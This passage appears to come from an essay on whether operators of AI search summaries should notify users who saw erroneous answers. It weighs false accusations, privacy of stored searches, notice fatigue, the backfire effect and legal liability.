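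A false accusation does most of its harm to the accused, who may lose a job or a customer because a reader believes it. The operator often can't be 99% sure that someone is innocent, but it can be that sure that the accusation does not appear in its sources. In the Munich case, the cited article did not mention the publishers. The notice should therefore say that the answer had no basis for the claim, without saying that the person is innocent.

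An error in the museum's founding year doesn't justify interrupting anyone, but a wrong closing date for an exhibition might if the reader is about to travel to see it. If a wasted trip counts as a loss of 5 points and a notice has a 20% chance of preventing it, the notice is worth nearly 1 point until the exhibition closes and nothing afterwards.

An operator should check a correction carefully before sending it, because a second notice retracting the first would make people doubt both. In February 2021, Facebook added the claim that Covid-19 was man-made to the list of false claims it removed. It stopped removing that claim in May because, Rosen wrote, the virus's origin was still being investigated. A notice sent between those dates calling such a post false would have presented an open question as settled.

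### Privacy and stored searches

To send a notice, the operator needs a record of who saw which answer. Such records can reveal searches about drugs, debts or crimes, which are among the most private things people type. Keeping them longer just to send corrections could do more harm than the errors. The notice itself can also reveal a search, for example when a correction about an HIV drug appears on a shared family tablet.

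An operator can limit the first risk by using only the search history that people have already chosen to keep. It could also store the list of past answers on each person's own device, which would download all recent corrections and look for matches, so the operator would never learn who had one. For the second risk, the lock screen could show only that an earlier answer has changed, with the details behind the person's password. Facebook's experience suggests that those details must clearly identify the original answer.

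People who search without an account would get no notice. Product recalls have the same problem. A carmaker can write to registered owners, but a food company usually doesn't know who bought a particular jar, so it puts up warnings in shops. Similarly, a search service could show the correction for a few weeks to anyone who asks about the same drug, since some of them will have seen the wrong dose.

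### Too many notices

Suppose someone sees five AI summaries a day and 9% of them are wrong, the rate Oumi measured on hard trivia questions. If they were notified of every error, they would get about 164 notices a year, or three a week. Most would be about trivial details, and people would probably stop opening them before one about a drug dose arrived. If only one error in a hundred justified a notice, the same person would get one or two a year.

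Newspapers print corrections of small mistakes in a regular place. Few readers of the original article will see these corrections, but they interrupt nobody and leave a record. A public log could do the same for the error about the museum's founding year. It would also let outsiders see how long the operator took to correct its errors, which they currently have to piece together from news reports.

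### Does repeating the falsehood make it stick?

A correction usually has to mention the error, and researchers once worried that repeating it would strengthen people's belief in it. The 2022 review *How can we combat online misinformation?* reports no reliable evidence of this. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* describes a later attempt to reproduce an experiment on vaccine myths, which also did not find the effect.

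A correction that repeats a false claim can do harm by spreading it to people who had never heard it. A private notice avoids this because it goes only to people who saw the original answer. Anyone can read a public log, so an entry about a false accusation should leave out the name of the accused.

### Does a notice admit fault?

Company lawyers may object that a notice gives plaintiffs evidence that the answer was wrong and of when the company knew. The mailing list would also show how many people saw the answer. With such a list, Robby Starbuck could have cited a real count instead of the chatbot's own claim about the number.

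Not telling people also carries legal risk. The Munich court held Google directly liable for its summaries. In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) welcome the ruling as needed accountability. If a company is already liable for the original answer, a notice may reduce the damage it has to pay for. In a US defamation case, a prompt notice could also help show that the company did not recklessly ignore the truth.

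Many US states limit the damages a newspaper owes if it promptly prints a retraction. Those laws predate AI answers, so it is unclear whether they cover a notice from a search engine. Lawmakers could extend them to AI companies that quickly tell the people who saw a false claim that it was wrong, which would give those companies less reason to fix errors silently.
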